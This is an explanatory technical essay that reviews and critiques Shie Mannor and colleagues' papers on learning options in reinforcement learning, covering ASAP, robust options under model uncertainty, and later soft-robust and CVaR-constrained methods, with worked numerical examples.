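# Robust options and risk-conscious skills: Shie Mannor's work on hierarchical reinforcement learning

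## Options, robust decision processes and the kinds of misspecification

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Each decision brings a reward and changes the situation the agent faces next. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds behaviours that last many steps, such as dribbling a ball to the edge of the penalty area, so the agent can choose among a few of these instead of working out every small movement. Researchers call such a behaviour an option or a skill.

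Options are usually trained to maximise average reward in the training environment. Shie Mannor and his co-authors tried two other objectives. In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016) trained options to maximise the probability that the total reward reaches a set target. In *Learning Robust Options*, Mankowitz, Mann, Bacon, Precup and Mannor (2018) trained them to do as well as possible under the worst of several possible versions of the environment's dynamics. Mannor and Daniel Mankowitz were at the Technion in Haifa, Aviv Tamar at UC Berkeley, Timothy Mann at Google DeepMind, and Pierre-Luc Bacon and Doina Precup at McGill University.

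*Adaptive Skills Adaptive Partitions (ASAP)* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2016) came before the other two papers and gave a method for learning options together with the regions where the agent should use each one. The risk paper followed in October 2016. *Situationally Aware Options* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2017) reworked the risk paper in November 2017, using the term "vigor" for an option instead of risk. The robust-options paper, which uses ASAP in one of its experiments, appeared in 2018.

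### Decision processes and options

All four papers start from the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

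Both 2016 papers run experiments in RoboCup, a simulated soccer league. For a striker in this league, the state consists of the positions of the striker, the ball and the goalkeeper. Scoring a goal gives a large reward, and losing the ball gives a negative one. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value V(x) of a state x is the total discounted reward the striker can expect from there on. The Bellman equation defines this value recursively as the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state.

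Positions on a pitch vary continuously, so no table can list an action for each. The usual answer is a policy with adjustable parameters θ, which weigh features of the state such as the distance to the goal. Policy gradient methods then move θ in the direction that raises the expected total reward J:

θ ← θ + η ∇J(θ), where η is the step size.

The agent can estimate this gradient without knowing the dynamics. The probability of a whole episode is a product of two kinds of factor, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the policy's terms contain θ, and so

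∇J = average over episodes of [ total reward × Σ ∇ log π(action | state) ].

An episode with a high total reward therefore raises the probability of each choice made in it more than an episode with a low total reward does. The method guarantees at most a local optimum, and which one it approaches depends on where it starts.

Options add a layer of decisions above the basic actions. The definition goes back to Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), and *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), still uses it. An option has three parts: the states in which it may start, an intra-option policy that chooses basic actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. A "dribble" option might start anywhere outside the penalty area, kick the ball gently towards the goal and run after it, and become likely to stop near the penalty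 area. An inter-option policy then decides whether the striker should move to the ball, dribble or shoot. When each option runs until it stops, the choices among options form a semi-Markov decision process, so called because decisions can last different numbers of steps.

Options shorten the chain of decisions an agent has to learn, but Klissarov and colleagues point out that a fixed set of options may leave out the best behaviour. Their example is a ready-made skill for opening doors, which fails on a door that sticks and needs a jiggle.

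### Robust decision processes

An ordinary MDP has one set of transition probabilities, and an agent trained on it may do badly when the real probabilities differ. In *Learning Robust Options*, Mankowitz and colleagues give the example of a two-link robotic arm that has to lift a box. Arms of different lengths have different dynamics, and a factory that replaces its robots may get new ones with slightly different specifications. A policy trained on the original arm, the nominal model, may drop the box when it controls the new one.

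A robust MDP replaces the single transition model by an uncertainty set, the collection of models that the designer thinks possible. For a policy that takes action a in state x, the value becomes

V(x) = r(x, a) + γ · min over p in P(x, a) of E_p[V(x′)],

where P(x, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for that state and action, and x′ is the next state. The expected next value is the lowest that any member of the set allows. The robust policy is the one that makes this worst-case value as high as possible. The literature often describes the problem as a game against an opponent called nature, who picks the transitions after seeing the policy.

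The equation makes a strong assumption, called rectangularity, that the worst model can be chosen independently for each state and action. Without some such assumption, even finding the worst-case return of one given policy is NP-hard in general, as Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The proof connects this to the problem of finding a route that visits every node of a network exactly once and returns to the start, which has no known fast general method. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is NP-hard.

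Independent choices remove this difficulty. Nature's problem becomes an ordinary MDP, in which nature is the decision-maker and its "action" in each state is a choice of transition probabilities. Nature can minimise state by state, and applying the equation repeatedly converges to the answer, with the error shrinking by at least a factor of γ at each pass. Grand-Clément also shows that the independence assumption is nearly unavoidable. The robust Bellman equation above gives the right worst case for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the uncertainty set, once mixtures of its members are added, has this independent form. A similar equation holds under the weaker assumption that choices are independent between states but not between actions in the same state.

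The drawback is pessimism, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the pitch is either dry or wet and the striker does not know which. On a dry pitch, a dribble from midfield succeeds with probability 0.9 and the shot that follows scores with probability 0.5. On a wet pitch, the figures are 0.6 and 0.8. Dribbling and then shooting therefore scores with probability 0.45 on a dry pitch and 0.48 on a wet one. But the robust equation takes the worst case for each action separately, so it assumes a wet pitch for the dribble and a dry one for the shot, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If a long shot from midfield scores with probability 0.40 on either pitch, the robust striker takes it, even though dribbling first is better on both pitches.

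Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) had already objected in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* that using independent worst cases means assuming that everything goes wrong at once, "an event that rarely happens in practice". Their model caps the number of deviations from the nominal values. If nature must fix the deviating states in advance, the problem is again NP-hard, even when each state's uncertainty set is only a line segment. If nature decides as the process unfolds, and the agent sees each deviation after it happens, working backwards from the last step solves the problem.

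A cap of this kind suits faults that occur separately, such as storms on different legs of a helicopter route, but not the robotic arm, where a different length changes the dynamics in every state at once. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) notes that when transitions in many states depend on a few common factors, as they do here, letting nature choose independently in each state may be very conservative. *Learning Robust Options* nevertheless has nature choose this way, so the worst case in the equation can combine a long arm in one position with a short arm in the next, even though an arm has only one length.

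### Three failures under one name

"Misspecification" means different things in the four papers, so a claim about one kind is easy to mistake for a claim about another.

Feature-based misspecification means that the policy's features are too poor to express good behaviour. A striker whose policy takes no account of the goalkeeper will shoot straight at him however long it trains. A deep network learns its own features, so there the term covers training that ends with bad ones. Model uncertainty means that the dynamics are not known exactly, as with the arm. Reward-based misspecification is a flaw in the objective. Designers often add small rewards to guide learning, and a striker rewarded for every dribble may never shoot.

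These kinds of misspecification need different fixes. Better features don't correct a bad reward, and may only help the agent collect it more efficiently. Training against the worst-case arm length doesn't correct the reward either.

Mankowitz and colleagues define misspecification in the ASAP paper by its result, an unsatisfactory set of options and inter-option policy, and the later papers cite ASAP as a remedy for poor features. The 2016 risk paper says that earlier work on options had dealt only with features, and it addresses badly designed rewards. The 2017 revision drops that claim. It says that it addresses feature-based misspecification, adds a new experiment on it, and presents the old soccer comparison as an escape from bad local optima. This description is more careful, because an agent can get stuck on small rewards even when fully optimising the reward function would lead it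 to score. *Learning Robust Options* covers features and dynamics, but not rewards, under the name "model misspecification". Options are meant to correct for misspecified features, and robust training for misspecified dynamics.

### How ASAP learns options and where to use them

ASAP begins with K hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries in a space of state features. One hyperplane cuts the space in two, and K of them cut it into up to 2^K regions, each with its own option. The boundaries are soft. For hyperplane k, with features ψ(x) and parameters βₖ, the probability of being on the positive side is a sigmoid,

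P(bₖ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α ψ(x)·βₖ)),

where a larger α gives a sharper boundary. The K results, each 0 or 1, form a binary number, and that number is the index of the option. Within option i, a second set of parameters θᵢ sets the probability of each action. The whole policy is a weighted sum:

π(a | x) = Σᵢ P(option i | x) · P(a | x, option i).

With K = 2 there are four options. Suppose the first hyperplane separates positions near the goal (positive side) from distant ones, and the second separates a close defender (positive side) from a distant one. In some state the scores ψ(x)·β₁ and ψ(x)·β₂ are 2 and −1, so that the striker is fairly near the goal and the defender is probably not close. With α = 1 the sigmoids give 0.88 and 0.27. The four products are then:

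| Near goal | Defender close | Option | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.12 × 0.73 = 0.09 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64 |
| no | yes | 2 | 0.12 × 0.27 = 0.03 |
| yes | yes | 3 | 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24 |

Option 1 will probably run, and training may teach it to shoot. Raising α to 5 would lift its probability to about 0.99.

A single policy gradient trains both the hyperplanes and the options' policies. At each step, the agent records the option it drew and the action it took. The logarithm of their joint probability splits into a term for the hyperplanes and a term for the option's policy, so the same episode improves both. If the agent faces several tasks, the objective is its average reward over them, weighted by how often each occurs. A robust objective would instead use the lowest reward among the tasks. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the gradient goes to zero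 if the step sizes shrink suitably, which in practice means a local optimum.

The agent samples an option at every step. The ASAP paper's formal definition of an option includes a stopping probability, but the policy formula does not use it. A behaviour lasts only because the agent tends to stay in the same region for a while.

Options can make up for poor features because the boundary between them makes the agent's behaviour depend on its state, even when each option's own policy does not. In one of the paper's test environments, a wall divides a space into two rooms and the agent has to get round it to reach a goal. Mankowitz and colleagues gave each option the poorest possible policy, a fixed set of probabilities for moving north, south, east and west, whatever the state. The 2017 paper explains, for a similar layout, why one such policy fails. The agent has to go up and to the right to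 clear the wall, then down to the goal, but a fixed policy drifts in the same average direction everywhere. Two fixed policies solve the task when a hyperplane separates the regions where they apply. One heads up and right on the near side of the wall, and the other heads down on the far side. In the 2018 paper, two options balance a pole on a cart in the same way, one always pushing left and the other always pushing right.

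This is weaker evidence for hierarchy than it looks, because the hyperplane uses state features that the intra-option policies don't have. In the pole example, the probability of pushing right is the probability of being on the "right" side of the boundary, which is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of features. An ordinary policy without options has the same form if it is given the same features. The example therefore compares a policy that can use the state with one that cannot, and it does not support the statement in *Learning Robust Options* that options are "necessary" to mitigate poor features.

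ASAP provides better evidence that dividing the state space into regions is useful in itself. In a three-room environment, the agent learned to use one option in two separate places. In the two-room environment, it needed about 35,000 episodes to learn the first task, but only 5,000 to learn a flipped version. The boundary hardly moved between the two tasks while the agent relearned the options completely, so it was reusing its knowledge of where behaviour should change. Adding more regions there did not help. The final reward was about the same with one, two or three hyperplanes, and the agent mostly used two options each time.

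The designer still has to choose the features that define the boundary. When Mankowitz and colleagues added a defender to the soccer task, the shape of the learned regions depended on which of the defender's coordinates they included. The striker learned to dribble around the defender when they included the y coordinate.

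## How robust options are learned

ASAP trains its options on a single transition model, whereas Robust Options Policy Iteration (ROPI), the algorithm of *Learning Robust Options*, trains them against an uncertainty set. A component called the critic estimates how well the current policy would do under the worst dynamics in that set. ROPI then adjusts the policy to raise that estimate and repeats the two steps.

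### The algorithm

ROPI starts from an uncertainty set, a nominal model, an option policy with adjustable parameters θ, a discount factor and some state features for the critic. If some quantity in the dynamics has an uncertain mean, the uncertainty set can cover a confidence interval for that mean, while the nominal model fixes one value. In their experiments, Mankowitz and colleagues instead drew five pole lengths or arm masses before training, and each one gave a transition model. The option policy can take any suitably smooth form, such as ASAP's weighted sum of options.

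The algorithm then repeats three steps until it converges:

1. The agent runs the current option policy in the nominal model and records what happens.
2. The critic uses these records to estimate the worst-case value of each state.
3. A gradient step changes θ in the direction that raises the worst-case value, according to the critic.

The agent acts only in the nominal environment. In step 2, the algorithm uses the other models to calculate which state would have followed a recorded state and action under each of them. This is easy for a simulated pole, because the programmer can change the pole's length in the equations. A physical robot cannot repeat a recorded moment with a longer arm, so its designer also needs a simulator.

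Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the five models lead to next states that the critic currently values at 10, 9, 7, 4 and 2. The first model is the nominal one. Ordinary learning would use the target 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for the value of the present state, while ROPI uses 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

If the critic's present estimate is 6, ordinary learning raises it and robust learning lowers it, on the basis of the same experience. The gap between the target and the estimate is the robust temporal-difference error,

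δ = r + γ · min over p of E_p[V(x′)] − V(x),

which is −3.2 here. The middle three models have no influence. The target would still be 2.8 if they all led to states worth 10, whereas averaging over the five original values would give 6.76. One bad model is enough to set the target, so a lot depends on what the designer puts in the set.

### Fitting the critic

With many states, the critic cannot store a separate value for each. ROPI uses robust projected value iteration, a method from Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*. It writes the value as a weighted sum of features, V(x) = φ(x)·w, and updates the weights by

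w_new = (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ (ΦᵀDr + γ ΦᵀDσ(Φw)).

Here Φ lists the features of every state, D holds the frequency of visits to each state, r holds the rewards, and σ gives the lowest expected next-state value under any allowed model. The equation is a least-squares regression of the robust targets on the features, with frequently visited states counting for more. The new weights change the next-state values and therefore the targets, so the regression has to run again. In practice, averages over the recorded trajectory replace the sums over all states.

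The repetition does not always settle down. Tamar and colleagues prove that it does if there is a number β below 1 such that

γ P(x′ | x) ≤ β P̂(x′ | x)

for every model P in the set and all states x and x′, where P̂ is the model that generates the data and both follow the policy under evaluation. No model may then make a next state more than 1/γ times as likely as the data-generating model does. With γ = 0.9 that allows an increase of about 11%, and with γ = 0.99 only about 1%. They concede that the condition may look "quite restrictive", and they show that the method can diverge if it fails in even one state.

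Transitions that end the process are exempt, which suits problems where the only decision is when to stop. They tested the robust policy on one such problem, deciding when to exercise an American put option, which is a financial contract unrelated to the options an agent learns. Over 200 experiments, the robust policy earned more than the ordinary one in the worse outcomes and less in the better ones.

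Mankowitz and colleagues cite this result without the condition. They state that each pass shrinks the largest error over all states, but Tamar and colleagues show this only for approximations that average values over groups of states. The condition fails for poles and arms at any discount factor, because their equations of motion are deterministic and a longer pole moves to a state that the nominal pole has probability zero of reaching. The repetition may still converge in one of the experiments, where the critic divides the pole's angle and speed into bins. If each combination of bins has its own feature, the critic averages over groups of states, and the repetition converges.

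### The robust policy gradient

For step 3, ROPI needs the gradient of J, the expected discounted reward under the worst model. Lemma 1 of *Learning Robust Options* gives it as

∇J(θ) = Σₓ d̂(x) Σₐ ∇π(a | x) Q(x, a).

Q(x, a) is the worst-case value of taking action a in state x and then following the policy. The weight d̂(x) is the discounted frequency with which the agent would visit x if every transition followed the worst model. The formula differs from the standard policy gradient only in using these two worst-case quantities.

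The formula treats the worst model as fixed, although changing the policy can change which model is worst. This is valid when only one model is worst. That model already minimizes the reward, so if a small change in policy shifts the worst model slightly, the shift has no first-order effect on the reward.

The true Q is unknown, so the algorithm has to approximate it. Lemma 2 gives a condition under which the approximation leaves the gradient exact. The approximation must have the form f(x, a) = w·ψ(x, a), with features ψ = ∇ log π(a | x), and w must minimise the squared error, weighted by d̂ and by the policy's action probabilities. At the minimum, the remaining error is uncorrelated with the features:

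Σₓ d̂(x) Σₐ π(a | x) [Q(x, a) − f(x, a)] ψ(x, a) = 0.

Since π · ∇ log π = ∇π, this means that f can replace Q in Lemma 1 without changing the result. The critic's estimate of Q may be inaccurate, as long as its errors don't affect the direction of the step.

Theorem 1 combines the two lemmas to show that ∇J tends to zero if the policy is smooth enough, the critic meets the condition, and the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. This is the "convergence guarantee" in the paper's abstract. As with ASAP, it guarantees a local optimum at best, which may be far worse than the best policy.

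### Where the guarantee and the algorithm part ways

The theorem describes an idealised ROPI. Comparing the theorem with the algorithm reveals the problems below, which the main text of *Learning Robust Options* does not discuss.

Lemma 1 weights states by how often they would occur under the worst model, but ROPI collects its data in the nominal model. Suppose the pole tilts far over 1% of the time at its nominal length and would do so 20% of the time under the worst model. ROPI then gives those states a twentieth of the weight that the lemma requires, and it gives no weight to states that the nominal pole never reaches. Its step is not the gradient of J, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also requires action values built from ψ, while ROPI's critic fits state values using the designer's features.

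Mankowitz and colleagues also assume that the critic can represent the optimal value function exactly. This is awkward in a paper about poor features, although those features belong to the policy and a designer can give the critic better ones. Even so, a critic that divides the state space into bins cannot meet this assumption for a tilting pole, because it assigns one value to each bin and the true value varies within a bin.

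Another difficulty is that J can have kinks. Suppose one model takes the agent to room A, where only moving right earns a reward of 1, and another takes it to room B, where only moving left does. The policy moves right with probability θ in either room. Without discounting, its worst-case reward is the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, which is highest at θ = 0.5. The gradient is +1 just below that point and −1 just above it. An agent that takes smaller and smaller steps will approach the best policy, but the gradient will not tend to zero, contrary to Theorem 1.

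The last problem is that options could have made robust learning less pessimistic, but ROPI does not use them in this way. It applies its minimum to single transitions, so the worst model can change while an option is still running. The lemmas do not depend on options either; they hold for any policy with parameters. In the earlier example of the wet and dry pitch, the striker settled for the long shot only because the pitch could change between the dribble and the shot. If dribbling and shooting formed one option and the pitch could not change during it, the worst case would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, and the striker would rightly dribble first.

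### What later theory supplied

Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the kinks for one kind of uncertainty set, R-contamination. In this set, the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − R and can be any state with probability R. They prove that the worst-case objective has a gradient almost everywhere, and that at the kinks their formula gives a sub-gradient (a generalised slope). The formula needs only data from the nominal model. It accounts for the arbitrary transitions by adding visits that start from the worst state.

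They also prove that their method reaches the best policy, provided that the policy has a separate parameter for each action in each state. The proof uses gradient dominance, which means that the gap between a policy and the best one is at most a constant times a measure of how much the gradient still allows the policy to improve. A policy with no improving direction must therefore be the best. The constant is 1/((1 − γ)μ), where μ is the smallest probability with which training starts in any state. With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 equally likely starting states, the constant is 10,000, so the gradient has to be tiny before the bound guarantees that the policy is close to the best.

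R-contamination is a weak form of robustness. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) show in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* that it amounts to an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the new factor is 0.81. An agent trained this way becomes more short-sighted and learns nothing about arms of other lengths.

Mannor returned to the mismatch between nominal data and worst-case visits in later work. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, whose authors include him, studied sets that contain all transition probabilities within a given distance of the nominal ones. When nature chooses separately for each state and action, the worst model has a simple form:

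P_worst(· | x, a) = P_nominal(· | x, a) − β u,

where β is the permitted distance and u is positive for states of high value and negative for states of low value. Take three states worth 10, 6 and 2, with ordinary Euclidean distance and β = 0.1. Nature then moves a probability of about 0.07 from the best state to the worst, and the expected next value falls by about 0.57.

Because the change has the same direction u everywhere, Kumar and colleagues can calculate the worst-case visit frequencies exactly from the nominal model. ROPI lacks this correction. On randomly generated problems, their robust gradient step took 1.2 to 4.9 times as long as an ordinary one, depending on the distance measure and problem size. For one of these measures, a rival method based on linear programming took 77 to 5,343 times as long.

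These experiments measured computing time, not how well the policies performed. There was still no unbiased way to estimate the correction from samples. The method would not apply directly to a robot arm with five possible lengths, because those lengths do not form a ball around a nominal model. The paper acknowledges that such a ball can contain "absurd models".

Wang, Ho and Petrik used a more general method with two nested loops. The inner loop searches for the worst model for the current policy, with a tolerance that shrinks each round. The outer loop then takes a gradient step, treating that model as the true one, so the visits and the values both come from the worst model, as Lemma 1 requires. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to more kinds of policy and reduced the claimed number of steps needed to reach an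 error of ε from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε. Both papers claimed convergence to the best policy even when nature's choices in different states depend on one another.

That claim was wrong. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that even with just two transition models, a policy can be suboptimal though no small change improves it. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* gives an example with three states and two models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and every small change raises it, while another policy has a cost of 0.1.

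Li also proved that finding the best policy for two models is NP-hard, using the old puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The agent sees the numbers one at a time and sends each left or right. Its cost is the sum of the numbers sent left under one model, and the sum of those sent right under the other. The worst-case cost is the larger of the two sums, so a policy that minimises it would solve the puzzle. For example, the list 3, 5, 8 can be split into 3 + 5 and 8, which gives a cost of 8 under either model. Random choices could keep the worst-case cost low without solving the puzzle, so Li adds an extra cost that penalises them.

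ROPI avoids this problem because it lets nature choose separately for each state and action. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* proves that gradient dominance holds in that case, and leaves open the case where nature chooses separately for each state but not for each action. Requiring nature to keep one of the five pole lengths throughout would be less pessimistic and more realistic, but it would put the problem in a class that is NP-hard in general.

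The benefit does not yet extend to the options that Mankowitz and colleagues trained, because the proof requires a separate parameter for each action in each state, and an ASAP policy shares a few parameters across the whole state space. For gradient methods on such policies, the only guarantee is still convergence to a local optimum.

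## Tests of robust options and the charge of over-caution

Mankowitz and colleagues tested robust options on two standard simulated control problems. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. Each time step with the pole within 12 degrees of vertical earns a reward of 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a hanging two-link arm up to a set height using only a motor at the elbow. It loses one point per step until it succeeds, for up to 500 steps.

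In CartPole, the nominal pole was 0.5 m long, and the uncertainty set contained five lengths drawn from a normal distribution over the range 0.5 to 5 m. In Acrobot, the link between shoulder and elbow had a nominal mass of 1 kg, and the set contained five masses between 1 and 5 kg. After training, Mankowitz and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes at each of several pole lengths or link masses.

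### Robustness "for free"

The first experiment used CartPole and linear features. An agent that pushed left or right with fixed probabilities, whatever the state, failed at every pole length. ASAP with one hyperplane gave the agent two such options and a boundary between them. Mankowitz and colleagues expected these options to balance poles near 0.5 m but fail on much longer ones, because ordinary ASAP had trained only at 0.5 m. To their surprise, the options balanced the longer poles as well, and searches over the learning settings did not change the result. A robust version of ASAP also balanced the longer poles, but had no room to improve on ordinary ASAP.

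They attribute this to the options' coarse regions. The boundary between them split the plane of pole angle and angular speed roughly in half, with one half for each direction of push. From any given state, poles of different lengths move to slightly different next states, but these usually lie on the same side of the boundary, so the same push is still correct. They conclude that linear methods with coarse features may sometimes get robustness "for free".

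This is one result on one task, and they did not test whether longer poles are easier to balance. Longer poles may be easier because, in the standard CartPole equations, gravity and the cart's push both turn the pole with an acceleration inversely proportional to its length. A pole ten times as long therefore takes about three times as long to fall, which gives the agent more steps to correct each lean. The nominal pole was the shortest in the test, so every change made the pole fall more slowly. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar result in MountainCar, another standard control problem, where several algorithms succeeded more often outside their range of training conditions than inside it.

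However, a deep network trained at 0.5 m did much worse as pole length increased, so the long poles were not easy for every controller. Having to learn Acrobot too may have harmed that network, but in *Deep Robust Kalman Filter*, Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor (2017) trained a network on CartPole alone, also at 0.5 m, and it did poorly at lengths far from 0.5 m.

*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides better evidence for the coarseness explanation. A deep network was trained on pole lengths between 0.45 and 0.55, with a limit on how much information about the state its internal representation could carry. It could then balance poles of length 6.8, and it generalised better than a network without the limit. Too strict a limit removed the benefit. This supports the idea that a coarser view of the state can help, and also shows that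 a deep network can balance long poles without worst-case training.

Options may deserve little of the credit, however, since ASAP's two constant options are equivalent to an ordinary linear policy.

### The deep network

For the second experiment, Mankowitz and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action so that the agent can take the best one. A single network with three hidden layers of 128 units had to learn both CartPole and Acrobot. They compared three versions:

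| Network | Last hidden layer | Dynamics used in the learning targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Shared by both tasks | Nominal only | Swung between the tasks and did neither well |
| Option DQN | One copy per task | Nominal only | Solved both, then declined as the dynamics changed, most severely in CartPole |
| Robust Options DQN (RO-DQN) | One copy per task | Worst model in the set | Solved both across the tested range |

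Each copy of the last layer, or "head", counts as an option. During a CartPole or Acrobot episode, only the head for that task acts and learns. Mankowitz and colleagues conclude that options correct for the poor features of the plain DQN and that robust training is "crucial" for coping with uncertain dynamics.

The experiment provides little evidence about options in the usual sense. The task determines which head runs, and that head stays in control for the whole episode, so the agent never has to learn when to start an option or switch. The network is closer to two separate policies that share their early layers. Mankowitz and colleagues chose the two-task setting because the case for robust options is "less clear" with one task. They did not report results for a robust DQN without the extra heads, which would have shown how much robust training achieves by itself.

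The comparison between the Option DQN and RO-DQN isolates the robust targets, but it gives RO-DQN more information, because its targets used five sets of dynamics and the Option DQN had only one. The tests covered poles from 0.5 to 5 m, exactly the range of the uncertainty set, and masses from 1 to 5.5 kg, barely beyond it. The result therefore shows that an agent benefits from knowing roughly which conditions it will face. It does not show that training on the worst of those conditions is better than training on all of them, because none of the agents was trained on all of them. The main text also omits the number of training runs for each network. Averaging over 100 test episodes reduces chance variation between episodes, but not between training runs.

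The formula printed for RO-DQN's error has a wrong sign:

δ = Q(x, a) − r + γ · min over p of E_p[max over a′ of Q(x′, a′)].

The last term should have a minus sign. With Q = 6, r = 1, γ = 0.9 and a worst next value of 2, the error should be 3.2, but the printed formula gives 6.8. An agent that reduced the printed error to zero would lower its estimate of an action whenever the prospects after that action improved. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the general error formula earlier in the paper has the right sign, and so does the one in Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor, which the paper cites for RO-DQN.

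### Ignoring how likely each model is

In *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019) criticize Mankowitz's method mainly because worst-case training ignores how likely each case is. The agent adapts to the worst case even if it is extremely unlikely, and becomes too cautious in ordinary conditions.

Suppose a walking robot has two gaits. The fast one earns 100 points on dry ground and 0 on ice, and the careful one earns 20 on both. Worst-case training picks the careful gait whether the ground is icy one day in two or one in a million.

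The experiments with RO-DQN could hardly have revealed over-caution. The total reward in a CartPole episode is capped at 200, so an agent that balances every pole perfectly loses no reward by preparing for the worst one.

Mannor's own group had already raised the objection. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2018) replaced the worst case with an average. The designer gives each model in the uncertainty set a weight, and the learning target uses the weighted average of the next-state values instead of the lowest one. Putting all the weight on the nominal model gives ordinary training, and shifting weight to the bad models makes the agent more cautious.

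The striker on the wet or dry pitch now chooses correctly. If both conditions are equally likely, a dribble succeeds with average probability 0.75 and the shot after it with 0.65. The product is 0.49, which beats the long shot at 0.40. This is slightly above the true figure of 0.465 because the method still averages each transition separately, as though the pitch could change between the dribble and the shot. This error is much less harmful than the worst-case estimate of 0.30.

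Derman and colleagues tested the idea on CartPole with a nominal pole length of 0.3 and five sampled lengths around it. Their agents did not use options. The ordinary DQN did well near the nominal length and got worse at more extreme ones. The robust DQN earned a steady reward at all lengths, but less than the soft-robust DQN near the nominal length. The soft-robust DQN also beat the ordinary one on longer poles. The robust and soft-robust agents used the same five models, so their results show that planning for the worst case lowered reward near the nominal length. The RO-DQN experiment did not include this comparison.

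The benefit depended on the weights, and with a different set the soft-robust agent performed much like the robust one. Derman and colleagues drew the weights at random, so their experiment shows that weights can adjust an agent's caution but not how a designer could find good ones.

Their simplest example is less convincing than the CartPole result. An agent chooses between founding a startup, teaching, and a middle course. The three choices have the same unknown probability of success, and the payoffs are:

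| Choice | Success | Failure | Average if success has probability 0.8 (nominal) | Average if it has probability 0.1 (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 100,000 | −100,000 | 60,000 | −80,000 |
| Middle course | 5,000 | −100 | 3,980 | 410 |
| Teaching | 2,000 | 0 | 1,600 | 200 |

The middle course has a higher average than teaching even at the lowest success probability in the set, so an agent that actually maximised its worst-case average would take it. Derman and colleagues instead present teaching as the robust choice, and their robust agent earned less than the soft-robust one. That poor result probably comes from the way the robust agent learned, and it is not evidence that the worst-case objective is too cautious.

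### Limiting the worst tenth

Averaging has the opposite weakness, because good enough outcomes can outweigh frequent disasters. If the ground is icy on 30% of days, the robot's fast gait fails on those days but still averages 70 points and wins easily.

Hiraoka and colleagues therefore combine the two aims. They minimise the average loss C, which is the negative of the total reward, subject to a limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With a fraction ε of 0.1, CVaR is the average loss in the worst tenth of cases:

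minimise E[C] subject to CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ ζ,

where the designer chooses the limit ζ. The cases vary both in the model and in the luck of the episode, and likelier models count for more. In the robot example, suppose the worst tenth must average at least 10 points and the robot has to settle on one gait:

| Chance of ice | Worst-case training | Average training | Average with CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
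| 1% | Careful | Fast | Fast |
| 30% | Careful | Fast | Careful |

At a 1% chance of ice, the worst tenth of the fast gait's days has one icy day for every nine dry ones, so it averages 90 points and meets the limit. At a 30% chance, the days in the worst tenth are all icy and average 0.

To train with this limit, the algorithm needs a form of CVaR that it can differentiate. Hiraoka and colleagues use a known identity,

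CVaR_ε(C) = min over v of { v + (1/ε) · E[max(0, C − v)] },

in which the best v is the loss that marks the start of the worst fraction ε. They then add the limit to the objective with a multiplier λ:

L = E[C] + λ · ( v + (1/ε) · E[max(0, C − v)] − ζ ).

The algorithm, OC3, adjusts the options and v to lower L and raises λ as long as the CVaR exceeds the limit. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, each point of loss beyond v counts eleven times, once in the average and ten times in the penalty. OC3 also adds a running account of the episode's losses to the state, so the agent can act differently when an episode is going badly.

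The tests used three simulated robots: a two-legged "half-cheetah", a two-legged walker, and a one-legged hopper that has to get past a slippery block. These are much harder to control than a pole on a cart. Hiraoka and colleagues varied physical quantities such as torso mass and ground friction. In the continuous version, they drew values from a bell curve cut off at both ends. In the discrete version, each quantity took its usual value with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. The half-cheetah's torso, for example, had a mass of either 1 or 13.

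They compared OC3 with three other ways of training the same kind of options: minimising the average loss, minimising the loss under the worst model, and minimising the loss in the worst tenth alone. They trained each method 36 times in each of the six settings, using different random seeds. OC3 did better in the worst tenth than average-loss training, and better on average than the two methods that minimised loss only in bad cases. It stayed within its CVaR limit in 213 of 216 runs. The limit was demanding because, for each setting, they used the best worst-tenth result achieved by any other method.

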